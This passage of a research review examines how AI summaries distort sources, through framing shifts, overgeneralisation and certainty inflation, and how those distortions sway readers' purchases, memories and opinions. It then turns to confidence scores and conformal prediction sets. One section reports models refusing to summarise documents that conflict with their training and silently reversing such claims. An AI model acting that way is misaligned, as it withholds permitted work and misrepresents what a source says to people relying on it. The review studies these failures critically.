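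For the second measure, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into thirds and used software that scores how similar two passages are in meaning. They counted a summary as favouring the start if its similarity score was over 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third, a cut-off they described to the paper's reviewers as a simple heuristic. In one test, Llama 3 8B summarised the three parts of each review separately, with equal space for each, yet the share of summaries favouring the start rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The score may therefore reflect something besides how much attention a summary gives to the opening.

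None of the 18 remedies tested worked in every case. Telling the same model to be unbiased and cover the whole text slightly reduced changes of tone in summaries of interviews but slightly increased them in summaries of reviews.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people, and Alessa and colleagues conceded this. The reviewer also objected that choosing what to stress is part of summarising. They replied that they had picked texts where a summariser should not exercise editorial judgement. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example that shows how hard this is to settle. A customer praises a tablet at length, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. GPT-3.5's summary covers all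 three. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a framing change, but a shopper might find the summary fair.

The purchase experiment tested whether such changes affect decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries and said whether they would buy. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, those who read summaries chose to buy 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

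The published abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points (84 minus 52, after rounding). In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy.

According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme framing changes. Each summary in the test had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment is good evidence that readers act on a reversed tone, but it can't show how ordinary summaries affect sales. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered the first four models in the table, only about 4% of review summaries made that kind of switch. More often, a positive review became neutral. With GPT-3.5, 7.9% of summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were less positive, so a shopper who read many of them would not necessarily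 buy more.

The paper's other well-known figure, a hallucination rate of 60.33%, comes from a task separate from summarization, in which models had to judge, without a source to consult, whether news items from after their training were true. Live Science mistakenly applied the figure to questions about the product reviews.

### Broader and surer than the source

Short summaries have little room for the qualifications that scientists write with much care. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing it from past to present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

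One abstract concluded that two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were already on certain treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

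Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Among summaries of the same 100 abstracts, 40 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained one, as did 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies increased the number for most of them, to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, but reduced it from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the changes counted are mild. One summary changed the abstract's finding that coffee "did not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat to "does not", which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were justified.

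Unlike the work of Alessa and colleagues, this study included summaries written by people. Specialists at *NEJM Journal Watch* had summarised 100 of the same articles for other doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the originals. The abstract reports that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but the figure (4.85) is an odds ratio. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the human rate.

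One possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible cause is that models overestimate the credibility of general claims with no stated quantity.

A model can change the certainty of a claim even when rewriting a single sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. In one report, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote this as space due to the disease. A doctor who read only the rewrite might start treating the disease.

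When asked simply to paraphrase, models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes accumulated when text was rewritten repeatedly, as happens when one program summarises another's summary. Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of medical examples after one rewrite and 40% after five.

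Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a word such as "suggests", so ordinary reports would give the models fewer chances to make mistakes. The judge was again a model, GPT-5.4-mini. People disagree a lot about how certain a sentence sounds, but the judge tracked their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, because this cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that this setting increased distortion, mainly by making claims sound more certain. A hospital therefore could not safely rely on it to prevent distorted summaries.

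Error rates for single sentences also do not carry over to summaries of whole patient records. Belem and colleagues used sentences because models are less likely to add unrelated material at that length. Someone summarising a long record must also decide what to leave out. Medicine has no agreed standard for an acceptable model-written summary, as Liu and colleagues note, so an overall error rate is hard to define.

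### Claims that a model treats as false

A model may also alter a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents, with each document presented as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in that one made a claim that fit what the models had learned and the other made a conflicting claim. A faithful summariser should report both equally well.

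All the models summarized the conflicting claims less faithfully than the agreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of 99% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Its summaries were much less faithful when it was asked to reason step by step first, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

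The type of failure matters more to a reader than the total. On documents about safety and social bias, Claude mostly failed by refusing to summarise (46.6%), which anyone would notice. It reversed the claim without any warning to the reader in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for Tulu 3 70B, an open model. Zahraei and colleagues traced how Tulu's faithfulness changed during training, using versions its developers had released from several stages. The model was faithful to 90.9% of these documents before training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 36.3% afterwards.

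The documents were artificial and many of their claims were false, so ordinary files would produce far fewer such failures. The risk is greatest where the reader needs to know what someone said, whether or not it is true, as with a witness statement or a patient's account of their symptoms. The models did better with contested opinions, and when given a plain request, every model faithfully summarised at least 86.6% of documents on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions.

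### News answers, and which rates have fallen

The broadest test on everyday questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in 45% of them. According to the EBU, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major errors of accuracy.

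These rates aren't directly comparable with those for summaries, because an assistant also has to find its sources. Gemini also pulled up the average. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, its rate of significant sourcing problems was 72%, while the rate for each of the other three assistants was below 25%.

Errors have fallen most clearly in answers about news. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a February 2025 study, compared with 37% in a later study.

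In other tests, newer or larger models gave mixed or worse results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that broad conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts rose from 51 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, but fell from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Zahraei and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's gap between agreeable and conflicting claims was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Raters recruited by Liu and colleagues still preferred the human summary to those of the stronger models of early 2026 in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the researchers had people write new summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

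## How summaries change what readers believe, remember and choose

A distorted summary does harm only if it changes what someone thinks or does. The purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues showed that people act on a summary whose tone has flipped. But shoppers usually see a summary next to the reviews it is based on, and could use them to correct it. How well that works depends a good deal on whether they read the summary or the reviews first.

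### Summary first or reviews first

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 American adults, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags.

Participants learned about each product in three stages. They first saw the title, picture and description from its Amazon page. One group then read an AI summary of customer reviews, while the other read four of the reviews. In the last stage, each group read what the other had already seen. After every stage, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, so the change between consecutive ratings shows the effect of the latest text.

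To make summaries that differed only in their verdict, the researchers took Amazon's own summary of each product and rewrote its judgements by hand, keeping the same features and sentence structure. The camera's autofocus, for example, was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were real but shown without their star ratings. A favourable set had two five-star and two four-star reviews, and an unfavourable set had two one-star and two two-star reviews. Each participant saw all four combinations of favourable and unfavourable summaries and reviews, one for each product, so the summary contradicted the reviews half the time.

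On average, a summary moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The effect varied widely, as the paper's statistical model shows for someone whose previous rating was average:

| | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read before the reviews | up 0.30 | down 1.48 |
| Read after the reviews | up 0.16 | down 0.62 |

When an unfavourable summary came before the reviews, it lowered people's ratings of a product by about 1.5 points on a scale spanning four points. When the same summary came after the reviews, it had less than half that effect. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, the reviews moved people's feelings by about 0.7 points more than the summaries did. Someone who starts with a misleading summary can therefore recover if they then read the reviews.

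Wang and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring on whichever source comes first. That explanation fits the summaries better than the reviews, which gained nothing from coming first. Alternatively, people may treat a summary as a substitute for reviews and have little use for it once they have read some.

The stronger effect of unfavourable summaries fits earlier research on customer reviews, but part of it may come from the rating scale. Participants had just read the seller's description, and someone who already gives a camera 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. The statistical model adjusts for the previous rating, but it makes the same adjustment for both kinds of summary, which would not remove this problem.

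Shoppers can also end up worse informed by siding with the reviews, because a real Amazon summary draws on many customers and four angry reviews are a weak reason to reject an accurate one. In this experiment, the researchers altered the summaries and chose the reviews for their star ratings, so neither source was representative. The results therefore measure influence but can't show whether people relied on the better source.

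Participants spent no money and were buying for an imagined friend, so they wouldn't have to live with a bad camera. The researchers also acknowledge that real summaries tend to be more measured than their altered ones, so an ordinary summary would probably influence people less. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading, which leaves open how long the effect lasts.

A larger experiment found that position had a weaker effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

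Seeing a summary alongside the results shifted people's attitudes towards the summary's position by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with seeing the results alone. The summary added no information to the results, so it would not have changed an ideal reader's attitudes.

Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the shift in attitudes, though the difference was clear only for summaries about harms (about 0.26 points). Placement made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. One likely reason the effect was smaller than in Wang's study is that people could look at a summary in the middle of the page before anything else, whereas Wang's participants could not skip ahead.

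### Why distrust gave little protection

Participants in Wang's experiment found the reviews more helpful than the AI summaries, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." When they ranked the three sources by helpfulness, the reviews came first, with an average rank of 1.33. The summaries (2.36) ranked about the same as the seller's description (2.31).

Yet in about 28% of comparisons, a participant ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. Participants made the opposite mistake, ranking the summary higher when the reviews had moved their rating more, in only about 5%.

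Distrust seems to have helped mainly when people had to choose between two sources that disagreed. Those who read the summary first had no reviews to compare it with, but they still had to form an opinion. It is also hard to ignore a summary after reading it. A shopper can decide to disregard the claim that the autofocus is slow, but to undo its effect they would have to know what they would have thought of the camera without it.

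Wang and colleagues conclude that warnings meant to make people more sceptical may do little, because people are already sceptical. They suggest making people aware of the influence instead, for example by showing them afterwards which source swayed them most.

The 28% figure probably overstates how much people failed to notice. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked which source was helpful rather than which was influential. A person can know that a text swayed them and still consider it unhelpful.

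The measure of influence also favours whichever source comes first. Suppose an unfavourable summary lowers a participant's rating from 4 to 2, and unfavourable reviews then confirm it. The rating stays at 2, so the reviews count as having no influence, although on their own they might have caused the same drop. A participant who says the reviews mattered more could be right.

In the search experiment, distrust offered some protection against summaries about benefits, which reliably shifted attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. For summaries about harms, the shift in attitudes did not depend significantly on trust. Xu and colleagues asked about trust after people had seen the page, so a convincing summary may have raised some readers' trust.

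People have even less reason to be on guard when nobody is trying to persuade them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people's social and political opinions shifted after they read chatbot summaries answering simple questions about historical events.

### Correcting a report from memory

Some organisations rely on a person who was present to check a machine's account of what happened. For example, a police officer may have to check an incident report that software drafted from body-worn camera footage. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), the AI tools that police have used on such footage work only from the audio. Researchers have judged them on adoption and time saved, and have not checked whether each reported event appears in the recording.

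Software that drafts an officer's report from audio alone can miss a silent shove, and the officer then has to notice the omission. Giving the software the video as well may not be enough. Sim, Eiger and Kohno reported in September 2026 that 19 of 20 machine summaries of a video of a collision left out the collision.

The safeguard in such cases is the officer's memory, but reading the draft can alter it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report of it, which was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

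One explanation is that people lose track of where a memory came from. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* explains that the mind stores the source of a memory as a kind of tag, which can fade while the rest of the memory remains. An officer who reads in a draft on Tuesday that the suspect was holding a bottle may remember the bottle on Friday but forget reading about it. If the officer then checks the draft against memory, it will seem to match because the memory came from the draft.

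A missing event is hard to catch for a different reason: nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to recall it.

Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards. In one, people actively looked for errors as they read the report. In the other, they watched the body-camera footage. Both were largely effective at reducing the harm.

Looking for errors in the draft is quicker than watching the footage, but it can expose only mistakes that conflict with something the reviewer still remembers. The footage provides evidence that the draft has not influenced, but watching it takes time, and saving time is a main reason for using the software. The software may not save time anyway, since one trial covered by *From Weapons to Events* found that a report-drafting tool did not change how long reports took to complete. An officer could also write down the main events before opening the draft, much as some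 researchers ask reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing a machine's advice.

The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there would probably have a stronger memory and be harder to mislead. But officers may check drafts at the end of a long shift, after several similar calls. The experiment covered a single day, whereas a case can take months to reach court. An officer may then reread the report to refresh their memory, and pick up its mistakes again.

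### Summaries of what other people think

A summary of a discussion can also mislead readers about how many people hold each view. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One described the arguments in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

The percentages moved people towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The written accounts made polarised threads look balanced, and people who read these accounts changed their opinions less.

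A fair-sounding paragraph could have this effect. Suppose 45 of 50 comments oppose a new cycle lane and five support it. A summary might read, "Some residents worry about parking, while others look forward to safer streets." Nothing in it is false, but each side gets half a sentence, so the reader can't tell that opponents outnumber supporters nine to one.

A councillor who wants to know what residents think would be misled without the percentages. But for a resident who is still deciding about the lane, the number of supporters may be weak evidence about whether it is a good idea, and displaying that number could add to the pressure to agree. The better format depends on whether the reader wants to learn what people think or to decide who is right.

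*Narratives and Perspectives*, the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, notes that the language model GPT-4.5 wrote the threads and the researchers set a fixed reading time. It considers the findings most reliable where the summary appears before the comments. On a live site, people may scroll past the summary or return to a discussion over several days.

Summaries can also affect what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with simulated social media that AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more similar to the summary. If a summary leaves out a good argument, users may therefore be less likely to raise it.

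### Financial news and the benefits of summaries

*Bloated Disclosures* (2023) examined ChatGPT's summaries of company documents, which investors have a financial reason to read well. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and strengthened their tone, whether positive or negative. By the measures in the previous section, these shifts in tone would often count as framing changes. Yet the summaries explained the stock market's reaction better than the full documents did.

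Perhaps company documents surround their news with cautious filler, and the summaries brought out what investors had responded to. If so, a stronger tone can help a hurried reader. But the market's reaction reflects what investors believed, and they may have overreacted to the same points that the summaries stressed.

Summaries can also help less experienced readers take part. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment on online calls between investors and company managers. At companies whose disclosures came with AI summaries, questions were more likely to come from less experienced investors, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers. The paper's explanation is that summaries provide focal points for the conversation. This is useful if the summaries pick out the right points, but a risk missing from the summary may attract fewer questions.

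*Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study in which Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp compare stock trading and returns after 1,734 *Wall Street Journal* articles about 158 companies. About a third of the articles included an AI summary. The trades involved real money, unlike the purchases in the shopping experiments, but if editors choose which articles get a summary, a difference in trading could result from their choice rather than from the summary. The study therefore also tests recall in an experiment where business students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary.

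People can remember more from machine-written text than from human-written text when the machine's text is accurate. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated summaries of historical events with accounts written by people, including Wikipedia articles, and found that readers of the AI summaries recalled more facts. This is consistent with the findings on police reports, because a text that people remember well will mislead them if it is wrong.

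Evidence that summaries save time is more mixed. In the search experiment, people spent about as long on a results page with a summary as on one without. But they could not click on any of the results, so a summary could not have saved them time spent opening pages.

Some people skip the original when they can choose a summary instead. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports a field experiment on a video-sharing site in which informative summaries reduced views of the videos, in science as well as in history and the humanities. This saved time for viewers who wanted only the main point, but viewers who got a wrong summary were less likely to watch the video that would have corrected it.

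## Scores, confidence levels and sets of possible answers

A written summary can include doubts and qualifications, though the writer may leave them out. A score gives only one number, and a label such as "high risk" gives even less information.

### How an output becomes one label

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates each patient's chance of coming back within 30 days of going home. The discharge nurse's screen shows only "high risk". Information may have been lost at several steps before those words appeared.

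Many systems combine several models, and averaging their outputs hides how far they disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, researchers averaged the probabilities from five models that classified images of the ear, then gave clinicians only the resulting category, with no confidence figure. An average of 60% for a category could come from five models that each gave 60%, or from three that gave 90% and two that gave 15%. A doctor would probably want to examine the second case more closely.

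Forecasts of quantities also hide the spread of possible outcomes when they are given as a single number. A predicted hospital stay of six days may mean that nearly everyone stays five to seven days, or that eight patients in nine go home after three days and the ninth stays for 30. Whoever assigns the beds would have to plan very differently for these two cases.

A display can also leave out a number's reference group, the people it describes. A 20% risk means that about 20 in 100 patients with this score come back. If a third of those patients live alone, the rate could be 40% for them and 10% for the rest. A nurse who knows that a patient lives alone might want to raise the estimate, but first has to know whether the model already accounts for this, which "20%" alone doesn't show.

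The last step in producing a yes-or-no classification is to compare a score with a threshold and keep only the result. In *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms*, readers judging heart function from X-ray videos saw both the classification and a score from 0 to 100. With the score, they could tell a borderline case from a clear one, although a 70 need not mean a 70% chance. If a lender refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off, the score is in practice the decision, which can matter in law.

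### Low, medium and high

Suppose the hospital calls a patient's risk of coming back low if it is below 20%, medium from 20% to 50%, and high above 50%. Three patients have risks of 49%, 51% and 90%. The screen shows the first as medium and the other two as high, even though the first two differ by only 2 percentage points and the last two differ by 39.

Labelling patients "high-risk" without showing their scores can waste a lot of effort. Suppose there are 200 high-risk patients, half with a 51% chance of returning to hospital and half with a 90% chance, and the nurses have time for 100 home visits. If they choose at random, they will visit about 70 patients who would otherwise have come back. If they can see the scores, they will visit about 90.

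Whether a label leaves out useful information depends on the decision. Suppose a return costs the hospital £1,000 and a visit always prevents it. If a visit costs £200, it saves money when the risk of return is above 20%. The hospital's low band ends at 20%, so the labels work as well as the scores. If a visit costs £600, it saves money only when the risk is above 60%. The "high" label covers patients on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't show whose visits would save money. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a calibrated probability lets readers apply their own costs, even if the model's developers had different ones in mind.

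Grouping scores into bands keeps readers from worrying about the difference between 30% and 32%, which few models are accurate enough to make meaningful. But at the edge of a band, an equally small difference puts two scores in different categories. Printing the number beside the label would solve most of this problem.

### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

The examples so far assume that the model is calibrated, so that its stated risks match how often patients come back. In symbols, for every probability b that it gives:

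P(outcome occurs | stated probability = b) = b

To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, a developer can group past answers by confidence and count how many were right. Suppose a model gave 400 answers with 60% confidence, of which 232 were right, 400 with 80% confidence, of which 280 were right, and 200 with 95% confidence, of which 160 were right. Its accuracy in the three groups is 58%, 70% and 80%, so it is overconfident by 2, 10 and 15 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 7.8 points.

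Neural networks often have this fault. As Hullman and colleagues explain, the last step in such a network scales its outputs to look like probabilities, but does not make them match how often the network is right. Developers can often correct the figures afterwards, for instance by displaying 70% wherever this model gives 80%.

A calibrated figure can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster could put the chance of rain at 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Conversely, a model that reported 99% confidence whenever it was right and 90% whenever it was wrong would be badly calibrated, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could spot every error.

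Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for a model's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting the calibration usually doesn't change this probability, because it adjusts the confidence scores but keeps the answers in the same order.

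In one experiment, 110 Americans watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. On their own, they were right 55% of the time. Each of four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, and only the AI's sensitivity differed between groups. At sensitivities of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78%.

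A fifth group had an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99. This group also reached 78% and did significantly better than the groups whose AI was more accurate but had a sensitivity of 0.89 or less.

Accuracy mattered so little because people can make up for many of the AI errors they know about. Suppose people know exactly when the AI is wrong, and their own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Over 100 rounds with the 66% AI, they take its answer in 66 and rely on themselves in the other 34. The group with the most sensitive 66% AI was right 53% of the time unaided, so it would get 18 of those 34 right, for a total of 84. The fifth group, whose AI was 55% accurate, was right 57% of the time unaided, and the same calculation gives a total of 81. The 11-point gap between the AIs shrinks to three points. Someone with no ability at the task can't correct the AI's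 errors, so for them only the AI's accuracy matters.

The experiment gave participants a good chance to learn how reliable the AI's confidence was, because it showed them the right answer after each of 100 rounds. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### What people do with a confidence figure

People pay attention to a model's confidence, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one". These participants switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence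 was high, as they should have, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no confidence figure.

This is probably because people and the model found the same cases hard. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model did better than people even on the cases where it was least sure, so warning them that it might be wrong was of little use.

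Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find a gain, though a small one. In their first experiment, 445 people made judgements about income, credit risk and students' results. Those who saw the model's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only its prediction, but only seven of 148 beat the model itself. A second experiment, with 600 people, found that showing the spread of the estimate instead of a single number made no difference. (The next section covers graphical displays.)

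The researchers had checked their uncertainty figures against the known answers. Nobody can do that for a new case, so ordinary confidence figures might help less. But the participants had the same information as the model, and confidence figures could be more useful to a doctor who has examined the patient and has information the model lacks.

A figure for the model's overall accuracy gives even less guidance, because it is the same for every case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI was about as accurate in the experiment, participants would have scored far higher by copying all its answers.

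The content of an answer can matter as much as the confidence attached to it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested an AI that judged whether statements were truthful, with five levels of confidence. People wrongly rejected its confident verdicts of deception. They may have been reluctant to call someone a liar on a machine's word.

### Lists with a guarantee

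A system can show a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence figure. The list is longer when the model is less sure. Conformal prediction is a way of making such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

Suppose a clinic has a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, and wants the model's lists of possible diagnoses to include the right one for at least 90% of patients.

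1. The clinic collects past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model. Say it has 99.
2. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. If the model gave 70% to what the patient really had, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the error rate it will accept. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score. Say it is 0.85.
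4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 55% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 12% for melanoma and 8% for ringworm, the list contains eczema and psoriasis. A patient with 96% for eczema gets a list of one. The guarantee is

P(right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

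If the new patient is like the earlier 99, the score for their right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list. A poor model produces longer lists, but they still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The guarantee depends on new patients resembling the earlier ones, so it may fail if the clinic buys a different camera or starts seeing more children.

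### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% describes the method's performance over many patients, but it is easy to read as a fact about an individual patient. In one example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a list of diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. Hullman and colleagues call this kind of reading a mistake, like the common misreading of confidence intervals.

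Suppose the clinic sees 900 patients with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 846 of the first group and 54 of the second, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate is 94% for common conditions and only 54% for rare ones. The clinic can ask for a guarantee that holds for each group separately, but this takes more data.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases the clinic might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give poor coverage. With 99 past cases, long-run coverage would fall between about 87% and 93% roughly two times in three. With 9,999 cases, the range would shrink to about 89.7% to 90.3%.

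The list also doesn't reflect how harmful each mistake would be. In the example, it omits melanoma, which the model gave a 12% chance. If that figure is calibrated, about one in eight such patients has a dangerous cancer. A doctor who saw the probability would probably refer them to a specialist, while one who saw only "eczema, psoriasis" might prescribe a cream. The list doesn't show that eczema is more than twice as likely as psoriasis, either.

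Lists of possible answers can also include too many. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists produced by conformal prediction with the sets of labels that several experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### Two trials that seem to disagree

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal list, which the researchers had set to contain the right answer about as often as the list of three.

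On all three tasks, people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given three answers. With the Reddit comments, for example, they scored 59.1% compared with 55.4%. They also chose an answer from the list about as often as the stated guarantee suggested they should, though this doesn't show that they chose answers outside the list in the right cases.

The fixed list was a weak comparison because it always had three answers in no particular order, so participants could not tell which one the model ranked highest. A conformal list often had only one answer, which revealed the model's top choice, and it helped most in those cases. The researchers did not test showing only the model's top answer. On the Reddit comments, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, more often than people were with either kind of list.

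Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include that comparison. They had 600 people label photographs from 1,000 categories with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. The top answers came with confidence figures. Some photographs resembled the model's training images, while others had heavy blur, snow or frost added to make them differ. The table shows estimated accuracy for some of the combinations.

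| Photographs | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, about 8 answers on the conformal list | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, about 30 answers | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, about 91 answers | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

A list only gave people more chances to pick a wrong answer when the photograph was easy. On hard photographs, the model's top answer was usually wrong, but the longer list at least contained the correct one. In the last row, however, people scored 52.2% with no help, so a list of 91 answers gave them no advantage. On hard familiar photographs, accuracy with conformal lists fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average list grew from about 8 answers to about 51.

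The guarantee doesn't apply to the altered photographs, because they differ from the past cases used to set the cut-off. In this experiment, the lists still contained the right answer for 90% of the hard ones, partly because the lists grew longer. People might do worse with the lists under a change that the model didn't detect.

The results of the two trials are fairly compatible. In the first, people chose among at most 20 answers, and the average conformal list had about two. In the second, lists could contain dozens of answers, and the alternative displays included confidence figures. A conformal list therefore seems to help when it is short, and when the model's single best guess is not good enough.

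Later work has tried to improve the lists. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an algorithm whose lists led to higher human accuracy than standard conformal ones. Other designs require people to choose from the list. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), these give better results than designs that leave the choice open. Cresswell and colleagues note that the first study of such a design used simulated experts, although a follow-up involved people. A forced choice also prevents the reviewer from correcting the system when the right answer is missing from the list, which could happen in one case in ten with a 90% guarantee.

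### A percentage attached to a student's paper

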